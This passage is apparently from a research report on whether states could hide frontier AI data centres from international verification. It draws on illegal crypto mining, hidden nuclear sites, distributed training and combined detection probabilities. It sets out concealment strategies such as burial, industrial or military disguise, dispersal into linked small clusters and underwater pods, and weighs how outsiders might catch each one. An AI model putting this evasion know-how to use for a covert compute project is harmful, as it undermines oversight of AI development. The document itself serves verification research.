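Malaysia's utility, Tenaga Nasional, uses meters in this way to narrow the search, and police have used drones with thermal cameras to find the buildings. The energy ministry counted 13,827 illegal mining sites between 2020 and August 2025 and put the losses at 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion). The average loss was about 330,000 ringgit per site, equivalent to about 740 MWh at 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour. A mine drawing 50 kW would take 20 months to use this much electricity, and one drawing 200 kW would take five. Many of the mines therefore probably ran for months or longer before anyone caught them.

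Kuwait's electricity is heavily subsidised, so miners there could afford to use large amounts of it at home. The country banned mining in 2023. In spring 2025, during a power shortage, officials identified about 100 homes in the Wafra area as suspected mining sites, some of which used 20 times as much electricity as a normal home. The electricity ministry said consumption in the area fell by 55% after the raids. The mines had accounted for most of the local demand, but some had presumably operated for much of the two years since the ban.

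Unlicensed mining in Iran reached the scale of a frontier campus but was spread across many sites. In June 2019, after an unusual rise in electricity use, authorities seized about 1,000 machines drawing around 1 MW in two abandoned factories in Yazd province. Six years later, the state utility was still searching for illegal machines and offering rewards to informants. When the government cut internet access during the June 2025 war, a utility spokesman said more than 900,000 illegal machines had gone offline and demand had fallen by 2,400 MW. Some of that fall may have come from businesses closing during the war, and the utility had an interest in blaming miners for its blackouts. But if the figure is even roughly right, more than a gigawatt of computing had been running on Iran's grid in places the utility hadn't found.

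## Underground, disguised and dispersed sites: the limits of detection

Iran's illegal cryptocurrency miners spread their machines over so many places that the utility couldn't find them all. A frontier AI campus is much harder to hide because nearly all its electricity turns into heat that has to leave a single site. A builder could put the campus underground, disguise it or split it into many small sites, but none of these would reduce the total heat.

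### Where a gigawatt of heat can go

If cooling water warms by 10 °C, the flow needed to remove 1 GW is:

1,000,000 kW ÷ (4.19 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) = 23,900 kg a second

That is about 24 cubic metres a second, over a third of the average flow of the Thames where it enters London. The campus could return the water to a river or the sea, but the discharge would form a warm plume. A river flowing at 240 cubic metres a second would be 1 °C warmer downstream. Satellites can map such plumes from coastal power stations. Because power stations produce them too, a plume wouldn't prove that a data centre was there, but one with no known plant beside it would need an explanation.

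Cooling towers need less than 2% as much water but have to stand outdoors. Cooling with air would take a flow of 83,000 cubic metres a second for the same 10 °C rise. Shafts releasing that air at 10 metres a second would need openings totalling 8,300 m², more than the area of a football pitch.

The ground can't absorb the heat for long either. One day's heat would warm 2 million cubic metres of rock by 20 °C, and rock conducts heat away very slowly.

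### Burial

An underground campus would hide its roofs and most of its plant, including much of the cooling equipment, generators and substations that Epoch AI uses to recognise AI data centres. Heat outlets, the power supply, equipment deliveries and signs of digging would remain.

Colossus 1 has about 340 MW of IT power in a 70,000 m² factory, so a gigawatt at that density would need around 200,000 m². Newer racks are denser, so half that area might be enough. If the caverns were 8 m high, crews would have to remove 800,000 m³ of solid rock, which would swell to about 1.2 million m³ once broken. Piled 10 m high, the broken rock would cover 12 hectares, or 1,200 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image.

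If the crews dug out 40,000 cubic metres a month, excavation would take 20 months, the same time the well-prepared builder in the earlier example needed for the whole campus. Fitting out the caverns might take another year. These are rough assumptions, but they suggest building underground would delay a fast project by a year or more.

Building underground could still shorten the warning time. Satellite images can show tunnelling, as they have at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site, but they don't show what a tunnel is for, and mines, metro lines and hydroelectric plants all produce heaps of rock too. A government may also have a defensible reason to build underground. Emirati officials, for example, are considering mountain sites after the Iranian drone strikes. Analysts might see the excavation two years before the campus opened but recognise its purpose only near the end of construction.

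Seismic sensors can detect vibrations from underground machinery that is hidden from cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Damping could also weaken the vibrations.

### Heavy industry and military land

Inside an industrial complex, a data centre's steady power demand, large substation and waste heat would not look unusual. This disguise works much better for a small site than for a frontier campus. Paper mills, chip factories, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so a 10 MW data centre would resemble many other sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest drew up to 500 MW. Very few factories use a gigawatt, so analysts could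 check them one by one.

Analysts looking for a data centre disguised as a factory could start with what the factory produces. If an aluminium smelter diverted 1.4 GW to a data centre, it would make about 880,000 tonnes less metal a year, and the shortfall would show up in other countries' import statistics. The data centre would also need cooling plant that a smelter doesn't have. Converting an industrial site probably takes around two years, so this kind of disguise needn't take longer than building openly.

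A data centre on military land is harder to observe because the government can keep out journalists, close the airspace and publish no permits. It can also refuse inspections without admitting anything. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that even a rule requiring states to declare their data centres could expose classified government networks.

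Satellites could still photograph a data centre built on a military base, and foreign intelligence agencies probably watch the important bases already. Construction there could be faster or slower than elsewhere. Approvals would be quick, but the builder might be limited to workers with security clearance, few of whom would have experience with liquid-cooled AI halls.

A site without a connection to the public grid would have trouble getting enough power. Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly arrange hundreds of megawatts, and they mention naval reactors, which produce from tens to low hundreds of megawatts each. A frontier campus needing 1.4 GW would take 14 reactors of 100 MW each, so their argument is more convincing for medium-sized sites.

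### How small a site can satellites recognise?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. They argue that cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as sites shrink.

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How distinctive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual beside a building of about 2,000 m² |
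| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A few air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43% of American commercial buildings |

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one classifier, built by Joshua Clymer to identify data centres in satellite images. The classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Those results are also consistent with a limit of 5 MW. A perfect score on a small sample is also weak evidence of reliability. If there were 20 large sites, a classifier that missed 14% of such sites on average would still have a 5% chance of finding them all.

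Recognising known data centres is also easier than searching a country for unknown ones, because a search produces false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of smaller American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, but the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so a search would have to rule out well over 100,000, even if most of their towers are small rooftop units. Cooling towers also cannot identify data centres with designs like Amazon's, which have none.

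Epoch AI's experience of looking for data centres suggests that the detection limit is higher than 10 MW. Epoch told 404 Media that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The 10 MW figure is probably the size at which an analyst can usually recognise a data centre when already looking at the right building.

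A site that stays under a fixed megawatt limit can also hide more computing each year. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site now has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW would hold about 8,400 H100e now and 22,900 in 2028.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders couldn't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. Even 100,000 H100e is less than a tenth of a frontier campus's capacity. A builder who wanted to hide more than 100,000 H100e would have to spread it across several smaller sites.

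### Training across many sites

Splitting a campus into smaller sites weakens nearly every signature of each site. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100 chips divided among 20 data centres. Each would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. They think a state could probably hide each one and could easily afford the split even if training cost 30% more.

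Whether the split would work depends on how well separate sites can train one model. In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, over links of at least 400 gigabits a second. Low-communication methods instead give each site its own copy of the model, which it trains for many steps before the sites average their changes. The sites can also compress these changes before sending them.

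Methods for training one model across several sites have improved quickly. Google DeepMind introduced a leading version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that DeepMind had since made such training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. In the improved method, the sites exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training while they do so. A 2026 version can also keep running when hardware fails and use a mixture of chips.

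The largest published run using this family of methods is Covenant-72B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). It has 72.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, so slow connections delayed them very little. But the model was only about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 140 times as many.

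Rahman built a simulation to estimate what larger runs could do and concluded that networks of small clusters could exceed every compute limit that governments have adopted or proposed. That conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the simulation's main efficiency estimates, which used models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies of a model. The simulation goes up to 250 times as many copies.

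Efficiency also falls as the number of copies of the model grows, because copies trained on different data drift apart and averaging them loses some of the progress. In Rahman's simulations, this effect alone leaves between 15% and 90% of the computing useful. At 50%, a four-month training run would take eight months or need twice as many chips. The main delay may therefore come during training rather than construction, since small sites don't need the largest power transformers.

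Pretraining, the first stage of training, needs the most communication. Rahman notes that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across sites. If developers do more of their training in those stages, a single large campus will matter less.

Companies already train models across several large data centres connected by fast private links, as Google did for its first Gemini models. Rahman also cites a study that found it technically feasible to connect 23 sites, totalling 10 GW, with 4,800 km of fibre. But those sites would average 435 MW each, far above the size at which satellites can easily recognise a data centre. Spreading a training run over a few big sites helps a developer who can't get enough power in one place, but does little to hide the run.

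### What dispersal multiplies

Matching a campus of 1.17 million H100e would take about 230 clusters of 5,000 H100s, before accounting for lost efficiency. Each cluster would need a power supply, cooling, network links and people to repair it. Their total demand of about 1.4 GW would still appear in the country's electricity figures, and in a country as small as Bahrain it would stand out as clearly as that of a single campus.

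The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, under which states would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. A secret network of smaller clusters would need tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also argues that the operators could never be sure that no technician would report it.

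The same reasoning applies to a few hundred sites. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of being exposed in a year, independently of the others:

- with 20 sites, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%
- with 230 sites, it is 1 − 0.99²³⁰ = 90%

But exposing one site wouldn't necessarily expose the rest. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, warns that investigators might find a cluster and still be unable to prove it belonged to a larger network. He also doubts they could identify distributed training from internet traffic. MIRI's confidence depends partly on inspections, which a haven outside the agreement could refuse.

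### Tracking chips or looking for sites

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking AI chips rather than looking for secret data centres, partly because small sites may be undetectable. They also note that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use when they wrote, so a rule covering all large data centres would include many that had no AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so governments have a manageable place to start counting them.

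Dispersed training is less efficient and so needs more chips, which makes chip tracking more useful. But tracking new chips doesn't find those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. That search gets harder the longer they wait, since manufacturers sell millions more chips every year.

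Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, from judgement rather than a count, that about a million of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners. They treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, because chips with known owners can still be in unknown places.

If the estimate of a million missing chips is in H100 equivalents, like the sales data behind it, those chips would have about as much computing power as the whole Abilene campus. Chip accounts alone therefore can't rule out a hidden frontier campus. But running the missing chips in one place would mean removing close to a gigawatt of heat, which is a stronger reason than the chip accounts to doubt that such a campus exists.

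Other researchers prefer to combine several kinds of evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that monitor traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar quantities
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

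Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, with satellite images and public documents only as less robust supplements. But they expect states to be able to get around the chip features and monitoring devices until the technology improves considerably. That leaves the three layers that rely on people, which are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work.

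Wasil and colleagues give more weight to satellites and list four other methods that need no permission from the suspected country: whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They expect each to have gaps that the others can partly cover. If satellites had a 70% chance of exposing a campus, and customs data and whistleblowers 50% each, the chance of missing it would be:

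0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%

In a haven, detection methods could fail together. A government that falsified its customs records and closely watched its workers might reduce both 50% chances of detection to 20%, which would raise the chance of missing the campus to 19%.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring construction sites, which narrows the disagreement. The practical difference is that if a haven refuses to cooperate, outsiders can still begin tracking chips in the countries that make and export them, but they need the haven's consent for inspections and monitoring devices.

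Whistleblowers need only a way to get information out. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud with 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million. A foreign government could offer similar rewards for information about a secret campus. A haven that hired specialists from abroad would depend on them to stay silent after they went home.

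## How long secret facilities have stayed secret

Nobody has publicly caught a state hiding a frontier AI campus, so estimates of how easily outsiders could find one are mostly theoretical. But states have hidden nuclear plants and missile sites. In the six cases below, the public learned of the site between 15 months and about seven years after work began. Foreign intelligence services often knew sooner, and outsiders recognised at least five of the six before the sites were operating.

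| Site | Work began | First known foreign detection | Public disclosure | Start to detection | Start to disclosure | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | Early 1958 | 1958–60 | December 1960 | Up to 3 years | 3 years | Aerial photographs, then reports from people in Israel |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | 1–2 years | 1–2 years | Intelligence sources and an exile group |
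| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Probably 2001 | 2005–06 | April 2008 | 4–5 years | 7 years | A tip about the region, then photographs from inside |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006–07, in tunnels begun in 2002 | 2006 | September 2009 | Under 1 year (4 from the tunnels) | 2–3 years (7 from the tunnels) | Air defences and digging, then secret sources |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | Not public | November 2010 | Unknown | 19 months | North Korea showed it to visitors |
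| Yumen missile silos, China | About March 2020 | Not public | June 2021 | 15 months or less | 15 months | Commercial satellite images |

Some of these dates are disputed. An Iranian exile group announced Natanz in August 2002 and usually gets credit for exposing it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

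When work at Fordow began depends on what counts as the plant. In *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, Brannan (2009) found no construction in an image from June 2006 but a lot of construction a year later. In *Summary of Report*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker say that Iranian documents seized by Israel in 2018 date the project to as early as 2002.

### Finding a site and recognising it

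Of these facilities, only the Chinese missile silos were exposed by satellite images alone. In June 2021, Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with the Middlebury Institute, searched commercial images of China's northern deserts and found about 120 silos under construction near Yumen. He knew what to look for because China had already built silos under similar large covers at a training area. The new silos were also about 3 km apart in a regular grid, a pattern that is hard to mistake for anything else. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field near Hami, where work had begun less than five months earlier.

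People had to tell analysts where to look for Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, and then that the building they had found was a reactor. According to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence had noticed contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists, and by 2003 judged that they were probably working on something nuclear. In 2005 it learned that they had a project in the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts searched images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates, but couldn't work out its purpose.

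Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide the building's resemblance to a North Korean reactor. The only good older image was taken after this work. The building had no visible ventilation or large power supply, and no cooling system was visible because pipes brought river water to an underground tank. In spring 2007, the United States obtained dozens of ground photographs, some taken inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images and concluded that the building was a reactor.

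Surveillance drew attention to Fordow but didn't establish what the site was for. Western services had expected Iran to build a second enrichment plant after Natanz was exposed. In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near Qom, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* reports that satellite images then showed extensive digging, but the mountain was one of several suspect sites. Some analysts thought it could be a decoy. The CIA became confident that it was a nuclear plant only in early 2009, using several kinds of sources, reportedly including infiltrated Iranian computers.

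Hot Air's *How Iran went nuclear* (2013) reports that Olli Heinonen, then a senior IAEA official, said a stranger walked into his office in autumn 2003 and told him Iran was copying its enrichment plant underground. If the account is right, the IAEA heard a rumour of the underground plant about three years before the CIA noticed the mountain.

In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at its Yongbyon nuclear complex with about 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Foreign satellites had monitored the complex for decades, but their images revealed little about the centrifuges because North Korea had installed them in an existing building. A builder who put AI chips in an old factory would have the same advantage, though the chips would need far more cooling.

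Official inspectors have depended heavily on tips. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors also need a location before they can take samples, as The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* points out.

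Once analysts know a site's location, they can date the work closely from satellite images. Researchers dated the start of a new Iranian site at Natanz to between 30 August and 14 September 2020, according to Defense One (2021). They also used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images, and found nine times as many at the site over the next three months. At Fordow, Iran claimed that construction had begun in the second half of 2007, but Brannan found building materials there in an image from June 2007.

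### How much warning there was

Iran began enriching uranium at a pilot plant at Natanz in 2003 and at the main plant in February 2007, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Other countries therefore had about a year's warning of the pilot plant and four and a half years' warning of the main plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran still not cooperating with IAEA*, Fordow started enriching on 14 December 2011. That was nearly three years after the CIA recognised the site. American officials had thought in 2009 that Fordow might be ready in 2010, so exposure probably delayed it.

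At Al Kibar, the warning was only about four months. The cooling system was among the last things to appear, as it is at many data centres. Syria finished the pump house and pipeline in early August 2007 and could then have started the reactor at any time, although it would probably have needed weeks or months of tests. Israel bombed the building on 6 September.

Israel and the United States spent some of those four months deciding what to do. The head of Israeli intelligence briefed the White House in April, and Israel wanted the United States to destroy the reactor. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that President Bush was constrained because American intelligence agencies, after the errors that preceded the Iraq war, were unwilling to support another attack based mainly on their findings. A government that recognised a hidden AI campus could lose time in the same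 way, especially if its best evidence came from a spy it couldn't reveal.

Early detection is more useful when a project still needs foreign suppliers. American spy planes reportedly photographed Israel's Dimona site in 1958. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* recounts that the United States formally concluded only in December 1960 that Israel was building a reactor there. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* suggests that if Washington had understood the project a year or two sooner, it might have pressed France and Norway to stop supplying it. A haven would be vulnerable to the same pressure only until it had its chips.

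### The facilities nobody found

The six cases can't show how often concealment works, because a facility that nobody has found can't be on the list. Suppose that outsiders have the same chance of finding a hidden site at any time and take five years on average. After five years they will have found:

1 − e^(−5/5) = 63% of the sites

The average delay for those sites would be only 2.1 years. Studying only the known cases would therefore underestimate how long secrets last by more than half. This bias is weaker for old projects, which have had decades to come to light, though some may never do so.

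North Korea probably kept a facility secret for much longer. In 2018, researchers publicly identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, in a building that dated from about 2002. The delay of about 16 years is more than twice the longest in the table, although American intelligence had reportedly known about the site for much of that time. Hecker also doubted that North Korea could have gone from nothing to 2,000 working centrifuges at Yongbyon in 19 months, and suspected that it had first developed them elsewhere.

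Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. States want bombs partly for deterrence and prestige, so most eventually announce them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI because, although a company would want customers for its model, a government could use one for years in cyber operations or weapons research without telling anyone.

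The public dates are also biased in the other direction, because intelligence services keep many discoveries to themselves and so appear slower than they are. The United States waited more than seven months after the Israeli strike to publish its evidence on Al Kibar, partly for fear of provoking a wider war. It may well have known about the Chinese silos before Eveleth did. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it is hard to tell from public information how small a hidden AI cluster intelligence agencies could detect by combining all their methods.

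### How a frontier campus compares

The figures for the nuclear sites are approximate.

| | Al Kibar | Fordow | Frontier campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat given off | About 25 MW | Probably a few MW | At least 1 GW |
| Size | One building of about 2,200 m² | Tunnels inside a mountain | 100,000–200,000 m² of halls |
| Foreign suppliers | North Korea | Few, since Iran made its own centrifuges | Chip makers, and usually makers of power equipment |
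| Time from start-up to a useful result | About a year, plus time to extract the plutonium | 6–12 months for one bomb's worth of uranium | Several months for one model |

A campus is likely to be harder to hide than the Al Kibar reactor, mainly because of its size. If cooling water warmed by 10 °C, removing the reactor's heat would take 0.6 cubic metres of water a second, which a buried pipe could carry, while a gigawatt campus would need 24 cubic metres a second. The reactor looked like an ordinary building because it lacked the large power supply and cooling plant that analysts look for, both of which a campus needs.

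More people would also know about a secret data centre than knew about Fordow. Within Iran's nuclear agency, only the most senior officials knew about Fordow, according to the American talking points *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*. Thousands of people worked on the Abilene campus. A haven could tell most of its workers that they were building a commercial data centre, but the specialists who installed the racks would know roughly how much computing power the site had.

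Satellite coverage has also improved greatly since Syria put up its false roof, so analysts could usually look back at images of a finished building's construction, although they would still need a reason to examine that building.

In other ways, a data centre is easier to hide than a nuclear facility. Nuclear work leaves physical traces that are hard to remove, while a data centre leaves nothing comparable once its owner has taken the chips away. The IAEA found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, and a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

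Data centres are also legal and common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the world had roughly 500 above 10 MW a few years ago, and the smallest resemble millions of ordinary commercial buildings. Iran had agreed to report its enrichment plants, so finding an undeclared one was itself evidence of a violation. A haven with no similar obligation could admit to having a data centre and lie only about what the computers were doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters between missile silos, which are easy to distinguish, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter could produce beer, vaccines or weapons.

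Air defences gave away Fordow, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal an AI campus. Since the Iranian drone strikes, Gulf states have had an ordinary reason to put air defences beside a data centre.

A haven's biggest advantage may be speed. The well-prepared builder in the earlier example finished a campus in 20 months, so a four-month training run would end in month 24. Dimona, Al Kibar and Fordow all remained unknown to the public for longer than that. A frontier campus would probably attract attention sooner because of its size, but finding it late would also have worse consequences. Bombing Al Kibar before it had produced any plutonium ended the threat from that reactor, whereas destroying a data centre after training would achieve little if its owner had already copied the model elsewhere. Daley writes that a monitoring system that finds a forbidden training run only at that stage provides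 information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

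## Could a haven host an unnoticed or very fast campus?

A haven probably couldn't finish a gigawatt campus without outsiders recognising it. It would have a much better chance with a data centre of about 100 MW in an old cryptocurrency mine, or with several small sites linked together. A campus built openly would give other states the most warning, but they might not manage to act on the warning.

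The estimates below are for an imaginary country with a peak electricity demand of 10 GW. They assume that:

- the government owns the utility, has its own gas and publishes no permits or hourly demand figures;
- it has signed no agreement that limits AI;
- it already has the turbines, transformers and circuit breakers it needs, and the chips arrive on time;
- foreign analysts buy sharp satellite images only when they have a reason to;
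- outsiders have "recognised" a site once they are fairly confident that it is a large AI data centre;
- training a model takes four months.

### Four cases

Months are counted from the start of work on site. Every figure in the table is an assumption or follows from one. A negative warning time means the site is already running when outsiders recognise it.

| Case | Fully operating | Likely recognition | Warning time | Plausible range |
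|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret 1 GW campus on new land | Month 24 | Month 14 | 10 months | 2 to 18 months |
| Secret 100 MW site in a converted mine | Month 15 | Month 24 | −9 months | 3 months to never recognised |
| Ten linked sites of 15 MW | Month 12 | Month 24 | −12 months | 3 months to never recognised |
| Open 1 GW campus at top speed | Month 15 | Month 1 | 14 months | 11 to 19 months |

The well-prepared builder in the earlier example needed 20 months. A secret campus might take four months longer, because the government would have to vet the workers and do without most foreign contractors. The site would have about 460,000 chips, 600 chillers and a 1.4 GW gas plant. Free satellite images would show the cleared land within weeks, but an analyst could easily mistake the site for a power station with a factory beside it.

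The first chillers would probably go up around month 12, and outsiders might need two more months to get sharp images and agree on what they showed. If the builder installed no cooling plant until month 20, the same two months would leave outsiders only two months' warning. If a supplier or worker talked in month 6, they would have 18 months' warning.

The exhaust from the gas plant would come too late to help detect the campus, because the plume is large enough to see only when the turbines are running hard. Gauld and colleagues infer from their work on Colossus 2 that turbines without catalytic controls emit about 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt of such turbines would emit 930 kg an hour, well above the 530 kg an hour at which they first detected the plume from the site's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi.

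The converted mine is harder to spot. A 100 MW supply would support 71 MW of IT power, or about 33,000 chips (about 83,000 H100e). The fifteen-month conversion time is a guess based on the pace of Core Scientific's conversions at Denton and Marble. The mine's electricity demand would hardly change, and the main visible addition would be around 43 chillers. At Denton, which its owner had announced, Epoch AI's first sharp image seems to date from nine months after the chips started running. The table uses the same delay, though analysts might take longer to find a site that nobody had announced.

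A coastal haven could try to put a site of this size under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a 100,000 H100e cluster in 75 to 100 pods on the seabed. At a depth of 35 m in open coastal water, the heat would usually disperse before a satellite could detect it. But construction would be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that the pods would need.

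Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. To fix many common faults, a technician has to unplug or clean a part, which is very difficult inside a sealed pod. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are easier ways to evade an agreement.

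The ten linked sites of 15 MW would hold about 4,900 chips each and 125,000 H100e in total. At the same failure rate, each site would have two or three interruptions a day, so it would need technicians close by. Newer chips may fail more or less often. The table allows only 12 months because the builder could work on all ten sites at once. There is no good evidence for the recognition date. A foreign analyst who found one site would see an ordinary 15 MW data centre and might have no reason to look for nine others.

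Colossus 2 is the model for a campus built openly. It had 239 MW of IT power after eight months and 946 MW after sixteen. A haven with a suitable empty building and its own turbines might be slightly quicker. Other states would know about it from the first month, but they would have only seven months before the first 240 MW was running.

At this size, secrecy doesn't seem worth the delay. It shortens the warning time by only four months and pushes the first trained model from month 19 to month 28. A haven that wanted a model quickly would do better to build openly, call the campus a commercial cloud project and say little about who will use it.

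### How the evidence combines

If the ways of discovering a site are independent, an analyst can multiply their chances of missing it, as in the earlier example. Assume that, before the secret campus opens, satellites have a 70% chance of exposing it, chip sales and trade records 60%, and people who know about it 50%. Then:

chance of missing it = 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%

For the converted mine, chances of 20%, 40% and 40% would be more realistic, and outsiders would miss it 29% of the time.

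Both results are too optimistic, because one cause can disable several channels at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no analyst is paying attention to the country. Then nobody buys the images or reads the customs records, and a worker who wants to talk doesn't know whom to tell. If each channel has a 10% chance of working in that case, the chances when someone is paying attention must be 85%, 72.5% and 60% to keep the averages at 70%, 60% and 50%.

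- with attention: 0.15 × 0.275 × 0.4 = 1.65%
- without attention: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%
- overall: 0.8 × 1.65% + 0.2 × 72.9% = 15.9%

The chance of missing the campus is now more than two and a half times as high, although no channel is worse on average. Over 90% of that risk comes from times when nobody is looking. If these numbers are roughly right, assigning a few analysts to likely havens would help more than buying better sensors.

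A silent government has a similar effect. It can withhold permits, electricity data and company accounts at the same time, which may leave an analyst with none of the three to compare. Cloud cover matters less, because radar works through it and a cloudy month makes little difference to a two-year project. But if a campus were built as fast as Colossus 2, a cloudy month could cover most of the six weeks between the image of the chillers and the first operation.

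Teague and colleagues recommend layering detection methods so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. That works only if the weaknesses have different causes. Satellites and foreign chip records are a good pair because a haven's government controls neither.

### From noticing to acting

Finding a building is often much easier than establishing its purpose. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes an inventory of 9,946 data centres worldwide, compiled from nearly 15,000 web pages. Its compilers screened 451 likely AI sites but could confirm only 181 (40%), even though most owners of the rest presumably weren't trying to hide anything. The compilers left those sites unresolved, since a lack of public evidence doesn't show that a site has no AI chips.

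Observers can sometimes tell what a site is for without knowing what hardware it will have. Journalists have described plans for a government-backed AI complex near Yiwu in Xinjiang, designed for thousands of high-performance chips. According to the technology outlet The Decoder, Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralised procurement of those chips.

A government that has recognised a campus then has to decide how sure it needs to be before it acts. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, draws a lesson from the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, where Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The final treaty left out underground tests. Governments facing a suspected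 AI campus would probably argue in the same way, which would use up warning time.

The deadline for acting also depends on the response. Blocking chip exports works only until the last chips arrive, which would be about three months before opening. That leaves roughly 11 months to act on the open campus and 7 on the secret one. Israel and the United States spent about four months deciding what to do about the Syrian reactor, and only two governments were involved. A coalition could easily take longer than seven months to agree on export controls, particularly if the haven had broken no agreement.

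Force would work later, but only until the owner had copied the trained model elsewhere. Brookings notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, but warns that host countries could gain leverage over the United States if much of the American AI industry came to depend on them. Washington would find it hard to threaten a campus full of American companies' chips, so a haven has a good reason to invite those companies.

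Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave the response to a violation out of their analysis, and much of the research on verification also concentrates on detection. This is a serious gap because detection of the open campus is practically certain, and the outcome depends entirely on the response.

### Who watches, and who would talk

Few public researchers watch small countries. Epoch AI covers mostly American sites, although it accepts smaller ones outside the United States to improve global balance. It usually finds sites through news, company announcements or existing databases, which a secret project would try to stay out of. SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres from satellite images, but sells its results privately to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Intelligence agencies have far more resources, but nobody outside them knows how much attention they give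 to possible havens.

Foreign chip makers and their governments are the most likely source of a warning. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to be diverted to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They tracked only selected shipments already under investigation, so a haven that had never attracted suspicion might receive chips without trackers.

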